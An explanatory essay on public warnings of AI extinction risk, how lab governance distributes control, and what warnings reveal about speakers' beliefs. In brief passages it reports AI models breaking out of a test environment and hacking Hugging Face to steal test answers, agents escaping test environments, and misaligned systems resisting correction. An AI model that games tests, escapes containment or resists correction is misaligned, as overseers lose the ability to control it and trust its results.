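# Technologists' warnings of AI extinction, and whether personal influence makes AI labs safer

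## Who has warned that AI could cause human extinction, and what say do they have in AI labs?

Extinction risk from AI is the chance that advanced AI causes the death of all humans. People who take it seriously mostly worry about misalignment, in which an AI system's goals or behaviour differ from what its developers intended, and about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors, perhaps faster than people could. A misaligned system far more capable than humans might resist correction, and people would then have no reliable way to stop it.

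Estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction are personal judgements about something that has never happened. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, puts the chance at 10% or more, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* (September 2026). Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on the methods behind modern AI, has put it at 10–20%, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

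Nanda works for a company that builds the technology, which is typical of people who give such warnings. Frontier labs are companies that train the most capable general AI models. The most relevant here are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (founded by Elon Musk and now part of his company SpaceX).

### What the public statements asked for

The best-known early warnings came from individuals. In October 2014, Musk said at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat and suggested that governments might need to oversee it. In December, the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. In January 2015, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates wrote in a Reddit question-and-answer session that he too was concerned about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly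 more capable than people, and did not understand why others were not. None of the three asked any company to stop anything, and OpenAI did not yet exist.

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit whose founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, published an open letter calling on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Elon Musk and the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed it. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not, and no lab paused. Tallinn, who had invested in Anthropic, said in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023) that he was disappointed. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that the company had a policy of not signing petitions.

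Two months later, the same heads of labs signed a statement that sounds more alarming. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, released on 30 May 2023, says in a single sentence that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed, as did Gates, Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who funds AI safety work. The nonprofit said it wanted to open up discussion of risks that people found hard to raise. According to its press release, staff confirmed each signatory by email or personal contact. The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked whether the statement was a marketing ploy.

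The pause letter specified an action, a start date and a class of systems, so anyone could check whether a signatory had complied. The extinction statement does not commit companies to any action. A chief executive could sign it and approve a larger training run the same day without contradicting it. He could also sign it while believing that the chance of extinction was 1%, since even a small chance of losing everyone may well deserve priority.

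In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further than it had in 2023. Its Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on building such systems until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and keep control, and until the public strongly supports it. The institute soon counted almost 65,000 signatures, including those of eight Nobel laureates, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed as individuals. The institute's list of notable names includes no chief executive of those four companies. Several of them run companies that have declared superintelligence as their goal, so signing would have meant asking governments to outlaw that goal.

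So the heads of the leading labs signed the statement that made no specific demand, but not the two that would have stopped work. Three letters are a small sample, and not signing does not prove that someone put profit first. A person can believe that AI might kill everyone and still think a six-month pause would be useless or a prohibition unenforceable. But the pattern is a good reason to check what a statement would require before counting who signed it.

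### "Pacing the Frontier"

The letter with the most support inside the labs is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of frontier labs. It appeared on 28 July 2026, one week after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. *Pacing the Frontier* argues that society may need the option to buy time, because the labs believe they may be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. It adds that competition keeps any single company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world has no means of slowing everyone together.

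The signatories make a narrow request. They ask the US government to support international work on technical and institutional tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of AI research done by AI. The letter does not list the tools. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, says the labs want neutral, government-backed rules that would bind every company at once, with some way to verify that a slowdown is happening. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, told Nolan that they did not want a pause. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, says the staff urged the government to slow development, but the letter does not ask for that.

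The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the launch-day list: 1,134 people, of whom 867 gave their names and 267 stayed anonymous. By 2 August the figure that the software developer Simon Willison quoted had reached 1,324. Amodei signed, along with several other co-founders of Anthropic. So did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, names neither Altman nor Hassabis among the key signatories, and remarks on the absence of xAI. He also quotes a rough count by company, made on the evening of the launch with staff numbers from LinkedIn:

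| Company | Signatories | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

The low percentages are weak evidence of what the other employees think, since most employees of these firms do not build models and many may never have seen the text. The signatories' seniority is more informative.

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies, a change for Anthropic, which did not sign petitions in 2023. OpenAI placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future", and neither company committed to slowing anything down in the meantime. Meta declined to comment to Gold, and Google had not replied to her by the time she published. Meta's chief scientist signed the letter, but The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* reported that Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive,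 complained the same day that rival labs' talk was full of doom.

People signed the letter for different reasons. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that humanity must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive. His colleague Dean Ball wrote that he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, only that a plan should exist. The letter does not use the word "extinction". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about AI for longer than most, objected that a phrase like "emerging risks" lets the public think of hacking while signatories think of the end of humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the wording is deliberately vague but defends it as necessary to get so many signatures, and he is probably right. Because the wording is vague, a signature alone is weak evidence that the signatory fears extinction, and better evidence that he or she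 expects AI research to speed up soon.

In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that humans could lose control of it. With that, a senior figure at each of the five labs had voiced some version of the concern. *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (The National, 2026) reports that at least 80 researchers, executives and academics, including Tegmark, called Anthropic reckless that same month, just before its initial public offering. They objected that the company warns of self-improving AI while racing to build it first.

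### What counts as a say in a lab

A lab's safety practice is everything it does to limit harm, including tests, safeguards, security, spending on safety research, and decisions to delay or cancel a training run or a release. For example, OpenAI announced on 28 September 2026 that it had held back a model more powerful than those it was selling. Company law determines who has the power to make such decisions, and people without that power may have far more money at stake than those who have it.

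Board members vote on a company's largest decisions, including who runs it. Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind and sat on its board. A board observer may attend meetings but has no vote. Microsoft, then OpenAI's biggest backer, took an observer seat after OpenAI's leadership crisis of November 2023 and gave it up in July 2024.

Shares differ in the same way. A voting share lets its owner vote on shareholder matters, such as the election of directors, while a non-voting share carries only a claim on the company's value. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public, describes both kinds. Each Class A share has one vote, but Class N shares, mostly held by strategic business partners, have none unless the law requires it.

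Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public purpose. Its purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Directors may still favor shareholders in a given case.

Two further shares at Anthropic give their holders power over the company but no claim on its profits. One belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, and lets the trust choose a majority of the board. The other belongs to a company that the seven founders own together, and carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* gives Amodei's own holding as about 241 million Class A shares before the sale, or 3.6% of the class, falling to 3.2% afterwards. At the $83 a share that press reports expected, the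 shares he keeps would be worth nearly $20 billion, counting options and stock awards at full value. They give him about 1.6% of the votes. He has much more control through his one vote in seven over the founders' joint share.

Google owns about 14% of Anthropic, a stake that Nolan (2026) valued at roughly $135 billion in an earlier article. But legal filings reported by the New York Times in March 2025 showed that Google had no voting rights, board seat or board observer at Anthropic.

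The seven people below have all publicly warned about AI, but their positions differ widely. In *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman*, Rai collects the most recent warnings by lab leaders, which mention hacking and loss of control but do not explicitly mention extinction.

| Person | One warning | Role or financial stake |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | October 2014: AI is probably humanity's biggest existential threat | Co-founder of OpenAI; founder of xAI; chief executive of SpaceX, which now owns xAI |
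| Sam Altman | September 2026, to the UN Security Council: people might be unable to understand advanced AI or to step in (Rai) | Chief executive of OpenAI; told the US Senate in May 2023 that he held no equity in it |
| Dario Amodei | September 2026, in an essay: misaligned agents could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months (Rai) | Co-founder and chief executive of Anthropic; 3.6% of its Class A shares before the public sale (Financial Express) |
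| Demis Hassabis | October 2026, in Dublin: AI hacking incidents are early warning shots, and major ones could come in 2027 (Rai) | Co-founder and chief executive of Google DeepMind, which Google owns outright |
| Jaan Tallinn | April 2023: the new models are too risky, and perhaps nobody should build them (Semafor) | Early investor in DeepMind and once a director; led Anthropic's $124 million first funding round, but took no board seat |
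| Dustin Moskovitz | May 2023: signed the extinction statement | Investor in Anthropic's first funding round; main funder of Open Philanthropy, which gave OpenAI a grant in 2017 |
| Bill Gates | January 2015: superintelligence is a concern | Co-founder of Microsoft, which has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic; left its board in 2020; runs no lab |

Musk, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis can give orders inside a lab, although Hassabis answers to Google and the others to boards of varying independence. Tallinn, Moskovitz and Gates have to persuade someone who can. What does a warning show about a signatory's beliefs, when they may give up nothing by signing and may get rich from the technology? And does access to a lab's leaders as a friend, funder or director change what the lab does?

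## What does a public warning reveal about the speaker's beliefs and motives?

A chief executive loses almost nothing by signing a one-sentence statement about extinction, whether or not he believes it. Economists call such a statement cheap talk. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modelled a situation in which one person knows something, another has to act on it, and the first can say anything without penalty. They showed that cheap talk can still inform the listener, but that it has to become vaguer as the two people's interests diverge.

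Suppose the right level of worry about AI lies somewhere between 0 and 100. Only the speaker knows the right level, and his listeners consider every level equally likely. He wants them to end up 10 points more worried than they ought to be, and they know this. If he names an exact number, they will subtract 10, so he will add 10 in advance, so they will subtract 20, and so on until exact numbers no longer convey any information. At best the listeners can believe two messages, "below 30" and "above 30". They respond to "below 30" by settling on 15, the middle of that range, and to "above 30" by settling on 65. A speaker who knows that the right level is exactly 30 wants them at 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so he gains nothing by lying. At any lower level he prefers to say "below 30", and at any higher level "above 30". If he wanted his listeners to be 25 or more points more worried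 than they ought to be, no message could inform them at all.

People listening to a lab leader don't know how much he is slanting his account of the risk, or even in which direction. He might exaggerate the danger to make his product sound powerful, or play it down to avoid alarming customers. When someone with a stake in AI puts the risk of extinction at 10%, a careful listener should probably take that to mean the risk is high enough to worry about, and not treat the figure as precise.

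What people do can be better evidence than what they say. Michael Spence, in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), asked how an employer could recognise able workers when everyone claims to be able. Suppose a degree raises a worker's lifetime pay by $100,000. If earning it costs an able worker the equivalent of $60,000 in fees and effort, and a less able worker $120,000, only able workers will get one. The employer can then rely on the degree as evidence of ability, even if the course taught nothing. The degree is a costly signal, an act that demands so much that someone without the relevant quality or belief is unlikely to do it.

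An expensive act is evidence that a speaker believes a warning only if the act would be harder for someone pretending to believe it. Resigning from a lab meets this condition fairly well, because a researcher who thinks there is a fair chance that everyone will be dead in ten years gives up less, by his own reckoning, than a colleague who expects to retire on his shares. A billionaire who gives a safety charity a sum he will never miss shows much less about what he believes.

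### How much a warning should change a listener's mind

A listener can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to estimate roughly how much a warning reveals about the speaker's beliefs. Imagine 1,000 prominent people in AI, half of whom sincerely believe that it could cause extinction. Suppose that 60% of the believers issue a public warning, and that 40% of the others do too. Of the 500 people who warn, 300 are sincere, so a listener who hears a warning should raise the probability that the speaker believes it from 50% to 60%.

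Now suppose that 30% of the sincere warners also do something costly, such as giving up a fortune, and that only 5% of the insincere warners do. That leaves 90 sincere people and 10 insincere ones, and the listener should move from 60% to 90%. In symbols:

P(sincere, given a warning) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.6

P(sincere, given a warning and a costly act) = (0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.05) = 0.9

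These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. How much each act should shift the listener's belief depends on how much more likely sincere people are to do it than insincere people. Sincere people are 1.5 times as likely to warn, but six times as likely to do the costly act. Even without the warning, the costly act would have raised the listener's confidence that the speaker is sincere from 50% to about 86%.

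Of the 400 people who warned but made no sacrifice, 210 are sincere, so the estimated chance that any one of them is sincere is still 52.5%. On these numbers, a warner's failure to quit or sell his shares is only mild evidence of bad faith, though critics often treat it as proof, because most sincere people don't quit either. Repeating a warning adds less evidence than making it the first time, since anyone willing to say it once will probably say it again.

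"Sincere" here means only that the speaker believes what he says. A locksmith who warns his customers about burglars profits from the warning and may still believe it. An AI executive can likewise talk about extinction both because he fears it and because talking about it attracts investors. A commercial motive therefore doesn't show that the belief is false or faked, but it does make the warning weaker evidence of what the speaker believes. If the commercial reward were so large that 60% of insincere people warned, the same share as sincere people, a listener who thought there was a 50% chance that the speaker was sincere would still think so after hearing the warning.

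### What a percentage leaves out

A listener may be sure that a speaker is sincere and still not know what the speaker believes. A probability of disaster means little without a definition of the disaster, a date, and any conditions it depends on, and people who quote these figures often omit at least one of those details.

On 9 September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X that he thought there was a greater than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the post in full. The post gives a clear outcome and a clear deadline, roughly September 2036. The body of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) repeats Hubinger's figure correctly, but the summary above it gives the same odds for "this decade",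 which has only about four years left, and attributes the prediction to Anthropic researchers. The mix-up probably comes from the words of Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned and had written of "the end of the decade" without giving a probability.

*For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us* (O'Connell, 2026) attributes the estimate of about 10% to Coxon. Other readers may have taken it for Anthropic's. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* notes that Hubinger was giving a personal view and later called the risk from today's models low.

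Amodei's best-known number is harder to interpret. In September 2025 he said there was a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he meant scenarios that could destabilise society, create existential threats or involve severe misuse of AI. Extinction might account for most of that 25% or very little of it, so anyone who quotes the figure as his estimate of extinction risk is guessing. He also gave no date by which these scenarios might happen.

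Geoffrey Hinton came closer to endorsing his latest figure for the risk of AI extinction than to estimating it. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), he told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable. He also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

Conditions make these warnings even harder to compare. Nate Soares is clear about the outcome he has in mind, telling Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that he means "literally everyone on the planet dying". But the claim in the title of his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies only if someone builds superintelligence. Hubinger's figure has no such condition. Suppose one forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that a lab builds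 superintelligence within ten years and a 50% chance that it then kills everyone. Another thinks there is an 80% chance that a lab builds it in that time and a 12.5% chance that it then kills everyone. Both would tell a journalist "10%", even though the first thinks superintelligence would be as likely as not to kill everyone and the second expects it to arrive soon and probably go well.

Someone who forecasts extinction also risks almost nothing by being wrong, whereas most people who make alarming predictions, about a recession for example, can at least expect embarrassment. If humanity is still here in 2036, someone who gave a 10% chance of extinction by then can reply that the other 90% happened, and if humanity is extinct, nobody will be around to check. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Scripps News that scientific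 claims have to be falsifiable. Her standard would rule out many useful forecasts of single events, but she has identified why people can give extinction estimates with so little risk to their reputations.

### Do the people who give these numbers know something?

In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, first published in 2024, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that forecasters have no good way to justify their estimates of extinction risk to a sceptic. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents among similar drivers, but no comparable set of past events exists for extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from a giant asteroid because they have counted thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that relates small ones to large ones, but AI has no equivalent theory. That leaves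 the forecasters' own judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor write that they "aren’t drawing on any special knowledge, evidence, or models" that make their hunches better than anyone else's.

The Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in late 2022 in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to read off the chart.

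A good track record would not settle the matter either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a figure below 1%. That forecaster would report a one-in-a-million danger as 10,000 times more likely than it is. Yet under a common scoring method, it would take around 100 million forecasts to be reasonably sure of detecting the exaggeration.

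They also suggest why estimates might be too high even if no one is lying. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and then spend their careers among others who believe it. Within the AI safety community, they say, stating a high probability of doom has become a way to show commitment to the cause. The prospect of standing among their peers could tempt even people with no financial stake in AI to give a high estimate.

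When Narayanan and Kapoor republished the essay in 2026, as AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they found the newer figures no more rigorous, but added that they were not accusing forecasters of intending to mislead. Their argument shows that Hubinger's 10% is a guess, not that he made it in bad faith, and people do risk their careers on guesses.

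The claim about special knowledge is a little too strong for people inside the labs, who see models and test results first. According to Financial Express, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that internal results had made him more confident that progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. Such results are evidence about how soon very capable systems might arrive, but much weaker evidence about whether those systems would kill everyone. On that question, Pachocki is guessing like everybody else. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, accepts that expert guesses may be the best evidence available, but recommends that analysts also use ways of expressing uncertainty that don't require a single probability.

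### The case that warnings are good for business

Andrew Ng, who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI and co-founded Coursera, told an audience in New Delhi in October 2026 that the claim that AI could wipe out humanity is "ridiculous", and he gave three motives for making it (NDTV Profit, 2026). The first is publicity, because people repeat a claim that AI could end the world. The second is fundraising, since investors may conclude that anything so dangerous must be very powerful. The third is what economists call regulatory capture, in which an industry turns the rules to its own advantage. Companies that have spent billions training models would like governments to restrict the free models that research groups and rival firms publish.

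These incentives are real, but Ng named no executive who had acted on them, and an incentive is not evidence of a lie. He also has interests of his own, since he teaches people to use AI and public alarm might reduce demand for his lessons. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the warnings "cheap" and "made up" the same day, and a slowdown would reduce his company's sales. If a stake in AI counts against the people who warn, it also counts against those who dismiss the warnings.

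Other critics avoid the question of sincerity. Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning can be both alarm and advertisement, "intentional or not". He says companies spending so much on AI need customers to believe that the technology is extraordinary. A warning that AI could end civilisation also suggests that it can handle routine tasks such as answering emails.

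Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, also thinks it a waste of time to speculate about what the executives believe. She objects that talk of extinction lets them avoid the harms that AI already does. She also finds it suspicious that the chief executives spoke up in September 2026, just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. But they may have been responding to Coxon's resignation and to a summer in which AI agents had repeatedly broken out of their test environments. Lennard may still be right about the distraction, because her argument would hold even if every executive sincerely feared extinction.

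Ball (2026), in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, goes furthest towards accepting that the executives are sincere. He argues that Silicon Valley has spent years promoting a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, so successfully that the men "now seem to believe this myth themselves". If so, the executives are mistaken but honest, and Ng's explanation is wrong about them.

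It is less clear than these critics assume that fear sells. Lennard herself notes that AI shares had fallen in the days of the September alarm. Anthropic has raised about $141 billion in all, by the count in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, but its revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 would attract investors even if it never mentioned extinction. If warnings were simply good marketing, Nvidia and Meta would presumably issue more of them, but Huang and Mark Zuckerberg complain about doom talk instead. Perhaps warnings help only a company that sells itself as the careful one, as Anthropic does, which would make the marketing theory more plausible for Anthropic than for the industry as a whole.

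Ng's point about regulation is the easiest to check, at least in principle, because one can look at whom a proposed rule would restrain. A cap on the largest training runs would first restrict OpenAI, Anthropic and their closest rivals. A ban on publishing models for anyone to download would hurt the labs' free competitors without restricting the labs' own products. If a lab lobbied for the ban and against the cap, that would be good evidence for Ng's point. *Pacing the Frontier* is too vague to count for or against it.

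### Concern from before there was anything to sell

People feared extinction by AI before the products that this fear supposedly advertises existed. Just over a decade ago, O'Connell spent some months with people in San Francisco, London and Oxford who thought AI would probably wipe out humanity unless someone took very specific precautions. Many of them worked in AI. He writes that AI was then "basically an abstract notion", and that the group's leading figure was Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford. O'Connell did not believe them, so he has no obvious reason to make them look prescient.

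Some of the people who now run AI labs were worried about AI before their companies existed. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was founded, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Dario Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, five years before Anthropic was founded, though the paper is about accidents, not extinction. Neither man had a chatbot to promote at the time, but people can want funding or attention before they have a product. Someone who was worried in 2015 may also have stopped worrying after making a fortune.

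Private messages should be more reliable than public warnings because they aren't written for the public, but they can still be written to persuade, and few have come out. The best known is an email that Altman sent to Elon Musk in May 2015, which became public through their later lawsuit. Altman wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that someone other than Google should develop it first. This matches what he was saying in public. But Musk was already famous for fearing AI and rich enough to pay for a laboratory, and Altman was proposing one, so the email was also a sales pitch. Musk could be punished for lying when he testified in that lawsuit, but he was also trying to win the case.

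Many people who share the fear have less to gain from it. Ball notes that Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, has compared the industry's present course to playing Russian roulette with humanity. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI in the very near term. Most prominent warners do have something to sell. Soares has a book, and his institute depends on donations. But none of these people needs Anthropic's or OpenAI's share price to rise.

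Some well-informed people who don't run AI labs fear extinction from AI, so a well-informed executive could plausibly fear it too. That is a reason to start with a higher estimate of an executive's sincerity than if only executives gave such warnings. Agreement among those who don't run labs is not strong evidence that they are right, since they have read the same books and talked to one another for years.

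Amodei answered the accusation in 2025, when Anthropic was worth $183 billion. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, he said that his concerns were genuine, that people could already verify some of what he said, and that the rest would depend on the future. His answer is reasonable, but he would have given it even if he had invented the danger.

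### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon said that executives understate their fear in public. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and, according to Stanciuc, the industry as well. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. International Business Times also quotes him as saying that executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", although he says he hears the same people express fear in private.

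If executives issued warnings because they thought fear sold their product, they would sound more alarmed on television than in the office. If Coxon is right, the opposite is true. Hubinger's post the next day supported part of Coxon's account. He said that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe" AI could kill all humans. He added that Anthropic, his employer, was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Marketing does not easily explain that admission, since Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares three months earlier.

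However, Coxon named no executives and published no messages, so outsiders have only his word for what he heard. Managers who want to keep safety-minded employees also have a reason to sound worried in private. The State of AI reports that Coxon told the Wall Street Journal he had joined Anthropic for its reputation on safety, and there must be many others like him. A manager who sounds worried may be sincere, but his staff can't easily tell.

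Coxon's own beliefs are easier to judge, since he gave something up for them. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that Anthropic's employees must stay for six months before they own any of their shares, and that Coxon left after four. Earlier researchers who quit over safety had typically worked for years and already owned theirs. Forfeiting shares in a company that was about to go public is a good example of what Spence described. Someone who did not believe the warning would find it far easier to wait two more months before resigning.

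Coxon did not give up everything, since he still holds shares in OpenAI. The more than 115 million views of his post could also be very valuable to a 27-year-old who needs a new career. If Ng is right that doom talk impresses investors, the post may have made Coxon richer by raising the value of his shares, but if it frightened investors or brought regulation closer, it worked against his own savings.

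He told Axios that he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its rivals. This counts in his favour, because someone inventing a scandal would have been tempted to say that he had. His complaint, as Stanciuc describes it, was that the safety work is real but inadequate given the pressure the companies are under.

Coxon's resignation is strong evidence of his own beliefs and motives, but it reveals little about those of Altman or Amodei, who gave up nothing when he left. Similar evidence about them would require sacrifices of their own, such as pausing a training run or cancelling a profitable release.

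### How Anthropic words existential risk for investors

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic had to describe the dangers of AI to prospective investors. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press report, quotes the main passage from the company's share prospectus. Anthropic discussed concerns that advanced AI systems, if developed and operated without enough safeguards and oversight, "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It thought this especially likely if someone misused or weaponised the systems, or if the systems could operate with little supervision.

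If warnings of extinction impress investors, as Ng suggests in his account of fundraising, one would expect to find them in the founders' letter at the front of the prospectus, where the company makes its case in its own voice. In that letter the founders wrote that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good", which is also true of electricity. The stronger language is in the risk factors, the section that lists what might go wrong with the investment. There Anthropic tends to describe how a danger could affect the company. It warned, for instance, that models might develop too quickly for adequate safety measures, which could lead to accidents, regulation or a damaged reputation, and so "could adversely affect our business".

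Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. He thinks the company wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business. In his view, it is playing down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, which is the opposite of hype. Coxon said something similar about executives and the press.

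The wording of Anthropic's prospectus is not a reliable guide to its founders' beliefs, because lawyers shape every sentence. US companies must disclose the important risks to an investment when they sell shares to the public, and investors can sue if a prospectus leaves one out. Hardly anyone sues because a company listed a danger that never materialised, so lawyers include every risk they can think of. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. The State of AI is therefore only partly right to conclude that risk factors deserve more trust than Anthropic's earlier public warnings because the company makes them under legal liability. Liability deters a company from hiding risks, but does little to deter it from listing unlikely ones.

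By October, Hubinger had said in public that AI might well kill everyone within ten years. Leaving that possibility out of a prospectus would have helped any shareholder who later wanted to sue. A company would therefore almost certainly have included the sentence whether its leaders feared extinction or thought the idea absurd. By Bayes' rule, reading it should barely change anyone's estimate of what those leaders believed.

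The length of the warnings is not much more informative. Anthropic gave 93 of its 335 pages to risk factors. An earlier draft, which Reuters reviewed, had about 80 pages on risk and 48 on the business, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Musk's SpaceX devoted about 38 pages to risks when it listed in June, but that doesn't mean Musk is less than half as worried as Amodei.

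The tone of the founders' letter is slightly better evidence, because the law did not prescribe it. The founders chose to be reassuring, which counts a little against the theory that Anthropic uses extinction to attract investors, though buyers of shares on the open market may find talk of extinction less appealing than the earlier venture capitalists did. The letter does not show that the founders are calm. If they privately shared Hubinger's estimate, investors would certainly want to know, but the founders' lawyers would almost certainly advise them not to print it.

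## Why would someone who fears extinction from AI build it or fund it?

Jaan Tallinn has written that critics often ask him why he invests in AI if it worries him. People who fear AI and still build or fund it tend to argue that someone will build it whatever they do, that a careful lab can make AI safer by being among the leaders, or that their money displaces money from investors who don't care about the danger. Any of these arguments could explain why someone who fears AI would build or fund it, but each depends on disputed facts.

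### "If it's going to happen anyway"

Sam Altman used the inevitability argument before OpenAI existed. In a May 2015 email to Elon Musk, he wrote that if AI was "going to happen anyway," someone other than Google should develop it first. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces the email.

Musk reasoned in much the same way when he launched xAI in July 2023, four months after signing the letter that asked every lab to pause. According to Fortune (2023), he said that artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work) seemed to be coming. He saw two choices, "either be a spectator or a participant", and thought a spectator could do little to influence the outcome.

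Dario Amodei has made the case at greatest length. In January 2026 he published a 38-page essay that describes humanity as entering "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He argued that nobody could stop powerful AI or even slow it down much, because building it takes little more than data and computing power. If every company in the democracies stopped, he wrote, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going".

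Even if all of that is true, a worried person has reason to build AI only if they would do less damage than whoever would otherwise build it. A lab that brings dangerous AI forward by two years also takes two years away from the people trying to make it safe, even if AI was certain to arrive eventually. The argument therefore works only if AI would have arrived about as soon without the lab, or if the lab makes it safer by enough to make up for the lost time.

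Some critics deny that AI is inevitable. Mikhail Samin, an AI safety campaigner, rejected the claim that it is coming whether people like it or not, and suggested that the labs could not carry on as they do if the public knew what close followers of the subject know. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, complains that Amodei's essay essentially commits him to racing because others will go ahead regardless. A prediction like Amodei's can also help to fulfil itself, since governments are less likely to attempt a slowdown if the head of a leading lab tells them it can't work.

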